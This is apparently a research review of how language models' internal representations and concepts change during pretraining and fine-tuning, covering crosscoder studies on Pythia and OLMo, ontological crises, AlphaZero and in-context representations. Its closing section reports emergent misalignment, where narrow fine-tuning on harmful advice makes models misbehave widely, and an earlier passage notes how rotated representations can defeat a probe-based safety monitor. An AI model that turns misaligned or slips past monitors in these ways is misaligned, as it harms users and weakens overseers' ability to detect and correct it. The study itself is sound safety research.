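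With grokking, by contrast, the critics are right that a logarithmic graph makes a slow change look abrupt. In Power's million-step run, held-out accuracy starts to rise at about step 100,000, and the rise takes up a sixth of a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1, but 90% of a linear one.

Changes late in pretraining can look abrupt on both linear and logarithmic axes. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) examined 45 checkpoints from one training run of OLMo-2, an open language model, and counted retrieval heads, which fetch information from elsewhere in the text. The count stayed near 100 for the first 2,014 billion tokens, then rose about 3.5-fold to a plateau. If the rise took 200 billion tokens, it would fill about 5% of a linear axis and half that share of a logarithmic one. According to the paper, the abruptness may depend on this run's settings. Counting heads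 also requires a cutoff, so the count could jump if many heads strengthened slightly at the same time.

Rescaling the horizontal axis of a training graph can change how wide a rise looks, but it cannot remove the plateaus before and after it. Chen and colleagues checked this by replotting BERT's training against the size of its weights, their distance from their starting values, and the length of the path they had travelled. The sharp transitions remained on all three plots.

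The stage boundaries that Hoogland and colleagues found are slightly more sensitive. They looked for points where λ barely changed with the logarithm of time, and

dλ/d(ln t) = t · dλ/dt

A point where a curve is perfectly flat is flat whether training steps are plotted on a linear or a logarithmic axis, but a slow drift late in training looks steeper on the logarithmic one. The choice of axis changes the widths of the stages even more. Stage 4 lasted 8,500 steps and stage 2 lasted 5,600, but stage 2 is nearly three times as wide as stage 4 on a logarithmic axis.

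Developers who hope to notice a reorganization while it is happening will find the number of training steps it takes more useful than its width on a graph. In Olsson and colleagues' small models, induction heads took about 2,000 steps to form. The team saved a snapshot every 50 steps, so about 40 snapshots captured the change in progress. It saved its large models only each time the number of steps doubled. For the large models with up to 810 million parameters, only one snapshot fell between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, too few to tell a steady climb from a jump.

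## Internal features tracked through the pretraining of open language models

Earlier studies dated the formation of structures that researchers already knew to look for, such as induction heads and grammar circuits. Newer methods track thousands of features through a training run without a starting list of known concepts. These methods depend on open models whose developers publish checkpoints. Most of this work uses the Pythia models, which trained for 143,000 steps, or the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2.

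### One dictionary for many checkpoints

A language model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features overlap and no single activation corresponds to just one of them. A sparse autoencoder separates them by learning a dictionary of directions and rebuilding each set of activations as a sum of a few dictionary entries. Dictionaries fitted separately to two checkpoints are hard to compare, because entry 500 in one may not match any entry in the other. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints.

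Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used this method on Pythia. For each token x, they recorded the activations a_t(x) in the model's middle layer at every checkpoint t. The crosscoder combines these into one list of feature strengths f(x), then rebuilds each checkpoint's activations from that list:

f(x) = σ(Σ_t W_t · a_t(x) + b)

â_t(x) = Σ_i f_i(x) · d_{i,t} + c_t

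Here σ sets weak values to zero, and W_t, b and c_t are learned weights and offsets. The decoder vector d_{i,t} is the direction that stands for feature i at checkpoint t. All checkpoints share the same feature strengths, but each has its own decoder vectors. The crosscoder learns by minimizing

Σ_t ‖a_t(x) − â_t(x)‖² + λ · Σ_t Σ_i Ω(f_i(x) · ‖d_{i,t}‖)

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations, and the second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that grows with each feature's contribution. If the model at checkpoint t does not yet represent feature i, a long decoder vector d_{i,t} increases both terms, so fitting shrinks it almost to zero. The vector's length therefore indicates how strongly the model represents the feature at that checkpoint.

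Ge and colleagues checked this by training a separate linear probe to detect each feature at each checkpoint. The correlation between probe error and decoder vector length averaged −0.87, so features with longer vectors were easier to detect.

### A turning point near step 1,000

Researchers tracked features in the Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters across 32 checkpoints. Some features already existed in the randomly initialized networks before training. These weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then gradually faded. Most of the features that training produced began to form around step 1,000, 0.7% of the way through training. The time from a feature's first appearance to its full strength varied widely, so gradual and abrupt onsets occurred in the same run.

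The available checkpoints around the turning point are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000. A change that lasts from step 512 to step 2,000 takes up 1% of a linear axis, but about 11% of a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1.

In the smaller model, the team also compared each feature's direction at different checkpoints. A feature's direction before step 1,000 was nearly at right angles to its direction afterward. From then on the directions rotated slowly, and each feature's final direction still resembled the one it had just after step 1,000.

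The right angles are weaker evidence of reorganization than they seem. The comparison covers features that emerged during training, and most of these hardly existed before step 1,000. The crosscoder gives a missing feature a very short decoder vector, which could point almost anywhere. This model's activations have 768 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so they are nearly at right angles too. The result may mostly mean that these features were absent at first, not that the model moved existing concepts to new directions. (Even a real rotation need not change what a concept means.)

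The loss fell steeply before most features formed. Ge and colleagues compared the model's predictions with two simple statistics, how common each token is and how often it follows a given token. The predictions quickly came to match both, and by then the loss was close to the lowest value that a model with only these statistics could reach. Someone watching the loss curve would see the decline level off, as it does in most training runs, with no sign that thousands of features were about to form.

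Features that appeared later tended to be somewhat more complex. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time at which each feature was strongest.

Ge and colleagues also tested which features the 160-million-parameter model used to choose the verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Removing a few tens of features disrupted its performance, and keeping only a few tens was enough to recover it. Three features that track the phrase between subject and verb were each the most important at different points in pretraining.

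### Reorganization in the output layer

A token's score in a language model depends on the final activations and the token's row of weights in the output layer, so a change in either can change the model's answers. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted crosscoders to the rows of the output layer. They measured six kinds of change between checkpoints, including changes in feature size and direction, and searched for a period in which all six were high. To estimate how often this would happen by chance, they shifted the six measures independently in time and repeated the search 200 times. They also repeated the search on 400 random resamples of the features.

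| Model | Steps with the strongest reorganization | Share of training completed | Probability by chance | Resamples that gave the same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million | 512–1,600 | 0.4–1.1% | 0.005 | 370 of 400 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 512–1,600 | 0.4–1.1% | 0.005 | 283 of 400 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 512–1,600 | 0.4–1.1% | 0.04 | 222 of 400 |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 9,000–28,000 | 1–3% | 0.12 | 399 of 400 |

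The OLMo result cannot be distinguished from chance, since about one in eight shifted versions gave a peak at least as strong. The three Pythia results are not independent confirmations, because EleutherAI trained these models on the same text in the same order.

The rows became more meaningful over roughly the same period. For each of 35 broad categories, such as nouns for animals, He and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could tell from a token's row if the token belonged to it. In the smallest model, the median accuracy rose from 50%, which is chance, to 87% over the whole run. For 33 of the categories, the largest gain came between steps 128 and 1,000.

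The output layer also lagged behind the rest of the model. At step 512, a probe on the final activations of the 6.9-billion-parameter model correctly identified whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural 93% of the time, but the model chose correctly between "is" and "are" only half the time. By step 2,000, both figures were 100%. A sudden rise in a grammar score this early in training may therefore come partly from the model learning to express information it already had.

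Pythia's learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, increases until step 1,430 in a period called warmup. Since this falls within the period of reorganization, the training schedule might be the cause. He and colleagues tested the idea on models with 31 million parameters. Halving the warmup did not change the step at which the output layer's features changed most. Changing the learning rate of the output layer alone did:

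| Learning rate of the output layer | Step with the most change | Final loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter of normal | 2,048 | 3.41 |
| Normal | 1,024 | 3.38 |
| Four times normal | 512 | 3.37 |

The three runs ended with almost the same loss, although their output layers changed most at very different times. The difference did show in the early loss, which at step 128 was 1.2 nats lower in the fastest run than in the normal one. The team trained each model only once and mostly saved checkpoints when the step count doubled, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of warmup.

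### Expansion and compression

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, studied the overall shape of the activations instead of individual features. They collected the final-layer activations for the last token of many texts and measured the variance σ_i along each principal axis. If p_i is that axis's share of the total variance, then

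effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i · ln p_i)

The effective rank is roughly the number of dimensions the model uses. If 100 axes have equal variance, the effective rank is 100. If one axis has 90% of the variance and another has 10%, it is 1.4.

The loss fell almost steadily in the OLMo and Pythia models, but the effective rank went through three phases:

1. In the warmup phase, the effective rank collapsed while the learning rate was rising. Models at this stage produced repetitive text that ignored the context.
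2. In the "entropy-seeking" phase, the effective rank grew two- to threefold. In Pythia, the models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of mostly short word sequences in the training text.
3. In the "compression-seeking" phase, variance became concentrated along the main axes and the effective rank fell. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, came in this phase.

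The largest OLMo model in the study may have gone through further expansion and compression late in training.

Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a simple model with linear features and a cross-entropy loss. The model first separates the most common classes, which correspond to common tokens. Its representation then expands as it becomes more confident about them. It learns rare classes later, when no unused dimensions are left, so it has to encode them along existing directions. Directions with more variance grow faster, much as stronger modes do in deep linear networks, so the largest direction outgrows the others and the effective rank falls.

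Compression depends on two conditions: some classes must be much more common than others, and there must be fewer dimensions than classes. When the researchers removed either condition, compression no longer occurred. Both conditions hold in language models, whose vocabularies are much larger than their number of dimensions. Li and colleagues describe their findings on the language models themselves as mainly correlational.

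The phases show that change inside a model can switch direction while the loss falls steadily. They are weaker evidence of sudden change, because the expansion and compression phases are long, and in the simple model ordinary gradient descent turns one into the other without any special event.

A large change in effective rank also does not necessarily reflect a change in the information a model uses, because the axes with the most variance can matter little for a particular task. Removing the ten axes with the most variance changed a one-billion-parameter Pythia model's accuracy on science questions only from 84% to 85%. Keeping only those ten axes reduced it to 23%.

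### Representations that grow without a transition

The clearest case of gradual growth is the periodic features for numbers in *Convergent Evolution*, which strengthened without a sudden transition. The researchers trained a 300-million-parameter transformer on about 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They examined the vector e(n) that the model assigns to each number n from 0 to 999, and they measured how strongly these vectors repeat at a frequency ν:

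F(ν) = (1/√1000) · Σ_n e(n) · e^(−2πiνn)

If similar vectors recur every ten numbers, there is a peak at frequency ν = 1/10. A peak alone doesn't show that the model has a usable representation. The LSTM, an older type of network, had a larger peak at this frequency than the transformer, but a linear probe could not recover a number's last digit from its vectors. The researchers therefore tracked both the peaks and the probe's accuracy during the transformer's training. The probe's accuracy rose as smoothly as the peaks did, so the slow change in geometry did not hide a sudden change in what the probe could recover.

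Further experiments suggest why growth was smooth. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the last-digit probe scored 85 with ordinary text and 29 when the researchers replaced the numbers in each document with numbers from other documents. Limiting the model to two tokens of context gave 41, eight tokens gave 52 and 64 tokens gave 72. The model apparently combines many kinds of evidence about numbers, each of which is useful by itself, unlike the parts of an induction circuit. But the evidence for smooth growth comes from one model and one unusually regular set of concepts.

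Some of Ge's results also support gradual change. After the turning point, feature directions rotated slowly, and most features persisted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. A feature that begins at step 1,000 can persist for at most about 66%, since 11 of the 32 checkpoints come earlier. Similarly, He and colleagues found that the total size of the features in OLMo's output layer rose through most of training. OLMo, the only model in their study from outside the Pythia family, shows the least evidence of a concentrated reorganization.

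### Consistency across random seeds

Repeating a training run with a different random seed can show whether an internal change is a predictable part of learning or an accident of one run. Chang and colleagues found that the learning curves of individual tokens were largely repeatable across five language-model pretraining runs. The number representations are also consistent across models that differ in much more than their seed. In models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, linear probes could recover a number's parity and last digit almost perfectly.

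The task can determine whether different seeds lead to the same representation. *Convergent Evolution* also reports on transformers trained on addition alone, with two seeds for each of two training algorithms. On sums of up to nine digits, all four runs learned features with periods of 2, 5 and 10. On three-digit sums, the representations varied. With one algorithm, one seed produced a model that generalized late and the other produced one that never did.

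The researchers attribute the difference to how the model receives the numbers. In the longer sums, each number is split into blocks of three digits, and every block of the answer obeys

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

This favors periodic representations whose period divides 1,000. In the three-digit sums, each number is a single token and the total never exceeds 999, so the task does not favor any particular period.

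If an internal change comes at the same point in every training run, developers could find it in a trial run and watch for it in the real one. But the change can still be abrupt, like the spike in BERT's grammar structure.

The crosscoder studies provide little evidence about the effect of the training seed. Ge and colleagues analyzed one training run of each model. When fitting some of their dictionaries, He and colleagues varied the seed, which tests whether the measurement is repeatable but not whether the model would reorganize at the same time in another training run.

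### Missed and manufactured breaks

Twenty of Ge's 32 checkpoints come from early in training, before step 10,000. The last eight are about 13,700 steps apart, or nearly 30 billion tokens. Induction heads took only about 2,000 steps to form in Olsson's small models. A late change of that length could begin and end between two of these checkpoints, and it would look the same as one that took the entire interval. Adding checkpoints is difficult because the memory and computation a crosscoder needs grow in proportion to their number.

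Widely spaced checkpoints obscure the speed of a change more than its size, because the checkpoints before and after the change will differ unless it reverses in between. The slow average rotation late in training is therefore good evidence against a sudden, lasting rearrangement of most features in that model. It is much weaker evidence about rare features, because an average over thousands of features, like aggregate loss, can hide a complete change in a few of them.

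The search He and colleagues used has a related limitation. Each period they examined ends at about 3.2 times its starting step, for example running from step 30,000 to about step 95,000. The search adds up all the change in that period, so a reorganization that took 1,000 steps could score the same as one that took 60,000.

A crosscoder can also make a gradual change look like a break. It identifies a feature mainly by the inputs that activate it, and it uses the same feature strengths at every checkpoint. If a model's feature for the word "man" slowly broadens to cover "father", "uncle" and other words for men, the crosscoder might represent this as one feature that fades and another that appears. Ge and colleagues argue that the crosscoder should usually keep a shared feature together, but they found some splitting among very active features, where similar features had slightly different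 patterns of activation.

The measured shares of persistent and temporary features also depend on how the dictionary is fitted. When He and colleagues increased the sparsity penalty for one Pythia model's output layer and made another adjustment to the fitting, the share of features classed as persistent rose from under 1% to 83%. In another Pythia model, 24% of features appeared early and then decayed, but that share fell to 0.02% when the researchers refitted the dictionary without the checkpoints before step 256. The timing of the main reorganization was much more reliable. It fell at steps 512 to 1,600 in 20 of 21 Pythia dictionaries and in the next period in the other. The evidence for when the output layer changes is therefore stronger than the evidence for how many of its features are temporary.

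One published checkpoint appears to show a sharp break late in training. He and colleagues took activations from step 47,000 of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model and passed them through output layers from later checkpoints. The loss was 2.5 nats with the output layer from step 102,000, 5.6 with that from step 116,000, and 3.0 with that from step 130,000. The spike did not occur in the smaller Pythia model they tested in the same way. They consider it an anomaly in the step 116,000 checkpoint, but someone comparing only steps 102,000 and 116,000 could have mistaken it for a reorganization.

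### After the scores level off

The clearest reorganizations in these studies occur in roughly the first 1% of training, before a model has any trained values to disturb. They show that gradient descent can rearrange a model's internals quickly, but a capable model late in training may behave quite differently.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, provide some evidence about the later period. They fitted crosscoders to a few checkpoints at a time from Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, a multilingual model, each with about a billion parameters. For every feature, they estimated how much removing it would weaken the model's preference for the correct form of a verb. They then divided the size of this effect at each checkpoint by the total across the three:

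share at checkpoint c = |effect at c| / (|effect at c₁| + |effect at c₂| + |effect at c₃|)

Some features in Pythia persisted, while others mattered at only one checkpoint:

| What the feature detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word fragment "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
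| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The first two checkpoints are at about steps 500 and 2,000, on either side of the turning point that Ge and colleagues found. Accuracy on the grammar test rose from about 50% at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion, then stayed stable. Yet many important features were specific to either the second checkpoint or the last. The model came to rely on partly different features for the same task without any matching change in its score.

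BLOOM's changes are easier to interpret as restructuring. Early in training, it often had separate features for the same grammatical role in different languages, and many of these later merged into shared features. Between 55 and 341 billion tokens, the languages came to share many more of their most important features for number agreement, although accuracy was about the same at both checkpoints. Languages written in the Latin script converged most, while Arabic and Hindi remained more separate.

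Comparing two widely spaced checkpoints can't show whether these changes were sudden or gradual. Bayazit and colleagues chose checkpoints where they had already seen shifts in accuracy or activations, so their examples do not indicate how common such changes are. They labelled the features by hand, which involves some judgement, and estimated each feature's effect from gradients instead of removing every feature in turn.

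Post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, is more relevant to the worry about values. Li and colleagues followed the effective rank of Tülu 3.1, an eight-billion-parameter model, through three stages of post-training. It rose steadily while the model learned to imitate example responses and again while it learned from pairs of better and worse responses, then fell steadily during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. After 2,400 steps of this last stage, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than it had before the stage if given 16 attempts at each, but fewer if given 256. Reinforcement learning seems to have made good answers more likely while narrowing the range of solutions the model tried.

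The amount of pretraining can also affect how well later training generalizes. Li and colleagues fine-tuned successive checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter OLMo model on the same set of conversations from Anthropic. Checkpoints with more pretraining did better on new conversations from that set but worse on a different set of instructions. Further pretraining thus made the behavior learned in fine-tuning less transferable, at least in this model.

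## Whether a changed representation is a changed ontology

Researchers who compare checkpoints measure activations, weights and attention heads. These can change because the model has new concepts, or because it encodes the same ones differently. Only a change of concepts could leave a goal with nothing to refer to. To tell which has happened, researchers need a way to compare world models that doesn't depend on how either one encodes its states. De Blanc's paper on ontological crises proposed one.

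### Carrying a goal into a new model

In de Blanc's method, a world model is a finite list of hidden states. Each action moves the world from state to state with known probabilities, and each state produces observations with known probabilities. The agent has a utility function U₀ over the states of its old model and needs one for its new model. De Blanc looks for a map φ that turns each new state s′ into a probability distribution over old states s. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it corresponds to:

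U₁(s′) = Σ_s φ(s | s′) · U₀(s)

A second map, ψ, goes from old states to new ones. The method adjusts both maps until each model can simulate the other. For a given action, let T₀ and T₁ be the tables of transition probabilities in the old and new models, and let A₀ and A₁ be the tables of observation probabilities. The maps should satisfy these conditions as nearly as possible:

T₁ ≈ ψ T₀ φ and T₀ ≈ φ T₁ ψ

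A₁ ≈ A₀ φ and A₀ ≈ A₁ ψ

If the agent translates its new state into the old model, predicts an action's effect there, and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as the new model gives directly. De Blanc measured the mismatch with KL divergence and reduced it by hill-climbing, making repeated small improvements from a random start.

The test case was an agent that believes it is in a four-cell corridor and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best map in ten runs matched the ends with the ends and divided the new middle cell almost equally between the two old middle cells. The last column below shows the result of applying the same map to a different goal, in which each cell of the old corridor is worth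 one point more than the cell to its left.

| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if value rises along the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The original goal carries over exactly. The graded goal also carries over, but its steps are no longer equal, and the method doesn't determine whether they should be.

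De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It works only for finite lists of states, the search is impractical for large models, and the agent's sensors and possible actions must stay the same. It also requires both models to be written out in full, which nobody can do for a language model. More fundamentally, the method selects φ only for how well it preserves predictions. If two hidden states look the same, arise in the same way and lead to the same results, swapping them leaves the fit unchanged, even if the agent values only one of them.

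### Three tests

The same idea suggests three tests for networks whose states nobody has listed.

A readout test checks whether a simple formula, such as a linear probe, can still recover an old concept from the new activations. The formula has to be simple because a complicated one could recover almost anything. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) points out that scrambling or encrypting an image's pixels preserves the information but makes the image much harder to understand. Researchers should fit a new probe after the change, because the concept's direction may have moved.

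A role test checks whether the concept still affects the model's behaviour in the same way. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation "inert" in a given context if it plays no causal part in the model's response, even if a probe can decode it. Researchers can run the test by altering the activations that encode the concept and checking whether this changes the same outputs as it did before the representation changed.

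A distinctions test checks whether the new model has kept the old categories, merged two into one, or split one into several. Conditional entropy measures both kinds of change. H(old | new) is above zero if the new model has merged categories, and H(new | old) is above zero if it has split them. The woman with hay fever split her category of colds. If a third of the episodes she used to call colds were really hay fever, then knowing only that an episode fits her old category leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty about whether it was a cold or hay fever.

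A model that passes all three tests has changed its encoding but kept its concepts. If it fails only the role test, it has the same concepts but uses them differently. Merged or split categories are the clearest sign of a new ontology. A goal may then assign two conflicting values to a merged category, or its old value may suit only one of the new categories after a split, as with the woman's rule about avoiding her father.

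### A rotation that changes no concept

Suppose a network represents each animal as a vector a of two numbers, danger and size. A snake is (3, 1) and a cow is (1, 3). The probe w = (1, 0) gives the danger value, because w · a is 3 for the snake and 1 for the cow.

Now rotate all the activations by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The snake moves to (−1, 3) and the cow to (−3, 1). Every direction is now at right angles to its old position, and the old probe gives the snake a danger of −1. But a probe rotated in the same way, w′ = (0, 1), reads 3 for the snake and 1 for the cow, exactly as before. In general, for any rotation R,

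(Rw) · (Ra) = w · a

If a rotation R changes a layer's activations from a to Ra, and the next layer's weights change from W to WRᵀ, the next layer computes WRᵀRa = Wa. The model's output and its loss on every token therefore stay the same. The rotation changes the representation without changing the ontology.

If a network instead replaces the two numbers with their sum, the snake and the cow both become 4, and no probe can tell them apart. The average cosine between old and new directions could be higher here than after the 90-degree rotation, even though only the sum destroys a distinction. Such cosines, including those from before and after step 1,000 in Pythia, are therefore poor evidence of a new ontology.

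Rotating a model's representations can cause practical problems even if it leaves the ontology unchanged. A safety monitor that uses a probe trained before the rotation would give wrong readings as soon as the rotation happened. The model's own later layers would also misread the representations unless they had adjusted to match.

### New components, same algorithm

Real models also exchange parts while the computation stays the same. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked the circuits behind four simple tasks in Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of training. In one task the model had to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The finished models solve it in three steps:

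1. Some attention heads, including induction heads, detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Other heads use this information to steer the next group away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output, while copy-suppression heads make the repeated name less likely.

In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Another head specialized in successors, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this role towards the end of training, just as a head in the last layer took it over. The model's performance on the tasks stayed about the same.

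To check whether the algorithm had changed, the team disabled the heads responsible for each step and compared the damage with the damage from disabling everything that could affect that step. The first was generally more than 50% of the second, and more than 70% for the final step. This ratio stayed stable at all the checkpoints tested after the circuit formed, in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Tracking individual heads would have shown several abrupt changes, even though the model still distinguished the repeated name from the other one and used that distinction in the same way.

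This is good evidence that a sudden internal change need not be conceptual, but its scope is narrow. Tigges and colleagues worked out the algorithm the models used at the end of training and looked for it only at checkpoints where all its parts were present, so they could not have found a different algorithm that came before it. They studied one model family and easy tasks, and they expect harder tasks with more possible solutions may behave differently.

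### When AlphaZero acquires chess concepts

Chess has recognizable concepts that researchers can track during training. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself. McGrath and colleagues fitted linear probes for human concepts to the network's activations at successive checkpoints of a million-step training run. The concepts ranged from having two bishops to the overall evaluation of a position by Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program.

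Many of the concepts started to become readable around step 32,000. The probe for Stockfish's evaluation improved substantially only after step 16,000 and levelled off by about step 128,000. The team also predicted AlphaZero's own evaluations from a handful of concepts. The relative value of the pieces came first, mostly between steps 10,000 and 30,000, and king safety, threats and mobility became important from about step 32,000.

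Behaviour changed quickly in the same period. At the start, the network gave four common replies to the opening move 1. e4 a combined probability of 20%, as expected if all 20 legal moves were equally likely. Between steps 25,000 and 60,000, their share rose to 80%. The network adopted 1. e4 as its own first move within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of training.

Playing strength also rose fastest early on. The researchers had checkpoints play each other from two sets of openings and estimated the difference in Elo points, the standard chess rating:

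| Checkpoints compared | Gain from tactical openings | Gain from positional openings |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 32,000 and 64,000 | 365 | 343 |
| Steps 64,000 and 128,000 | 152 | 123 |

AlphaZero gained about 11 rating points per thousand steps in the first interval and about 2 in the second. The arrival of these concepts was therefore visible in its playing strength, which supports the gradualist view that a broad conceptual change affects performance. Two intervals are too few to tell whether strength rose steadily or jumped within them. The training loss wouldn't settle this either, because the network learns from its own recent games, so the loss at different checkpoints is measured on different positions.

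The rise in readable concepts is mostly acquisition, since a randomly initialized network has no chess ontology to replace. A later change looks more like reorganization. After about 100,000 training steps, probes for material imbalance, a score based on each side's combination of pieces, became less accurate in the later layers, though they still worked in an early one. Someone who probed only the last layer could conclude that the network had lost the concept. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses it in an intermediate calculation, or encodes it in a more complicated way in later layers.

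A probe's errors can also show which distinctions a network makes. In 12 of the positions with the largest errors, the probe predicting Stockfish's evaluation from AlphaZero's network favoured White much more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish leaves such exchanges to its search, so its evaluation function does not need to anticipate them. AlphaZero's network apparently does anticipate them, so its concept of a good position overlaps with Stockfish's but is not the same.

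The probes are correlational, so they address the readout test but not the role test. McGrath and colleagues explain why the role test is hard in chess. If a queen is pinned in front of its king, moving the queen out of the way also puts the king in check and changes many other concepts.

Concepts developed similarly in a second training run, but shared concepts did not always lead to the same choices. In a well-known position from the Ruy Lopez opening, two training runs put about 90% of their probability on a knight move, and two others put a similar share on a pawn move that is about equally good.

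### Words that rearrange within a prompt

A representation can also reorganize while the model is reading, without further training. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) assigned 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", to the cells of a four-by-four grid that the model was not shown. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, a long list of words from a random walk between neighbouring cells. At each step, the model had to predict a word from a cell next to the current one.

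The researchers averaged the activations for each word and measured how far apart neighbours on the grid were:

E = Σ A_ij · ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here h_i is the average activation for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. As the list grew longer, E fell and the words' activations formed a grid. Soon after E reached its minimum, accuracy began to climb much faster. On larger grids, the model needed more words to reach this point.

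The researchers called this a sudden reorganization from the words' ordinary meanings to new ones. It happens without any parameter changes, so it could not show up in a training-loss curve. But when they linked the days of the week in a scrambled order, the normal weekly circle still dominated the activations, and the new circle appeared only in weaker dimensions. By the distinctions test, the model had kept its old ontology of weekdays and added a temporary arrangement.

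A later paper, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026), argues that the model simply copies rather than using the grid. Consecutive words in the list are always neighbours, so induction heads can give valid answers by repeating pairs from earlier in the list. Disabling the 32 strongest induction heads cut accuracy from about 90% to 40% but left the grid intact. Disabling the 32 strongest previous-token heads cut accuracy to about 30% and also disrupted the grid. Disabling 32 random heads lowered accuracy by only about five percentage points.

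Previous-token heads may produce the grid as a side effect, because they mix each word's activations with those of the word before it. Arditi gave 16 words random vectors and added to each one the average of its neighbours' vectors. One round of this mixing produced a grid. But previous-token heads are active from the start of the list, so mixing alone doesn't explain why the grid appears only after many words.

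Lepori and colleagues tested whether models can use the grid for anything else. They showed four open models a random walk and then some examples of a rule, such as "move two cells down", and asked them to apply it to a new word. The best accuracy on the four-by-four grid was about 40%. Some models scored above 75% when the prompt gave each word's coordinates, so the rule was not the main difficulty. The grid was also weaker in the words' activations in the examples than in the walk. These representations pass the readout test but mostly fail the role test outside the original task.

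Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, defend a mixed account. They alternated between walks on a grid and walks on a ring made of the same words. When the two walks appeared in equal amounts, the grid and ring occupied separate dimensions of the activations, whereas the researchers expected pure copying to produce a single blend. They also found a direction in the activations that represented the difference between grid and ring. Adding it during a ring walk moved the model's preferences about 45% of the way towards the grid, while random directions had almost no effect.

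Their other evidence is weaker. Copying late-layer activations from a grid prompt into a ring prompt made the model favour grid links that never appeared in the ring prompt. But those links had almost certainly appeared in the grid prompt, so the copied activations may simply have contained a prediction made by induction. Their measure of the distance between neighbours also rose slightly with a longer context, from 0.785 to 0.828, although it should have fallen if a structure was forming.

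The case that these models suddenly form a new ontology is weak. Their geometry changes abruptly, and some information about the graph affects their predictions, but copying explains much of their performance, and they can seldom reason with the new geometry.

### A sudden change in values

In emergent misalignment, a model's values change, perhaps abruptly. Developers train a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as harmful medical advice, and it starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects too. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, each fine-tuned on medicine, finance or sports. The models answered 168 prompts from outside their training subject eight times each, and 27% to 35% of the answers were misaligned.

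Turner and colleagues looked for the moment of change in 2025, using a very small update to the model. Rank-one fine-tuning leaves a weight matrix W as it was and adds a product of two vectors:

W′ = W + b aᵀ

For an input x, the matrix's output changes by (a · x) b. The vector a determines which inputs trigger the change, and b is the direction in which the activations move. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), Turner's team found in 2025 that models of several families and sizes learned directions for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps, during which b rotated. Arnold and Lörch found in the same year that behaviour changed substantially later than the peak in the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss slopes at the current parameters.

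The gradient norm gives an indication of what the loss did. With plain gradient descent and a small learning rate η, one step lowers the loss by about

η · ‖∇L‖²

A peak in the gradient norm therefore suggests that the training loss was falling unusually fast. This inference is rough, because fine-tuning normally uses small batches and optimizers that rescale the gradient. If it is right, the internal change did show up in the loss, but the model's behaviour changed only after the loss had fallen fastest. The loss measures how well the model imitates the bad advice in its training data, so a faster fall would look like successful training and give no sign that the model was about to misbehave elsewhere.

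The form of the update suggests that the model's concepts mostly survived. If a probe w reads a concept from the output of the modified matrix, its reading changes by (a · x)(b · w), which is zero whenever w is at right angles to b. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, the update can move activations only along b. Later layers could still respond in complicated ways, but such a small change seems unlikely to produce a new ontology.

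*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* also describes earlier work in which misaligned models converged on similar directions under different training conditions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) isolated a representation of general misalignment that developers could monitor. If fine-tuning on different kinds of bad advice produces much the same direction, it is probably drawing on a distinction the model had already learned. The model can still represent the difference between helpful and harmful advice, but it now gives harmful advice more often.

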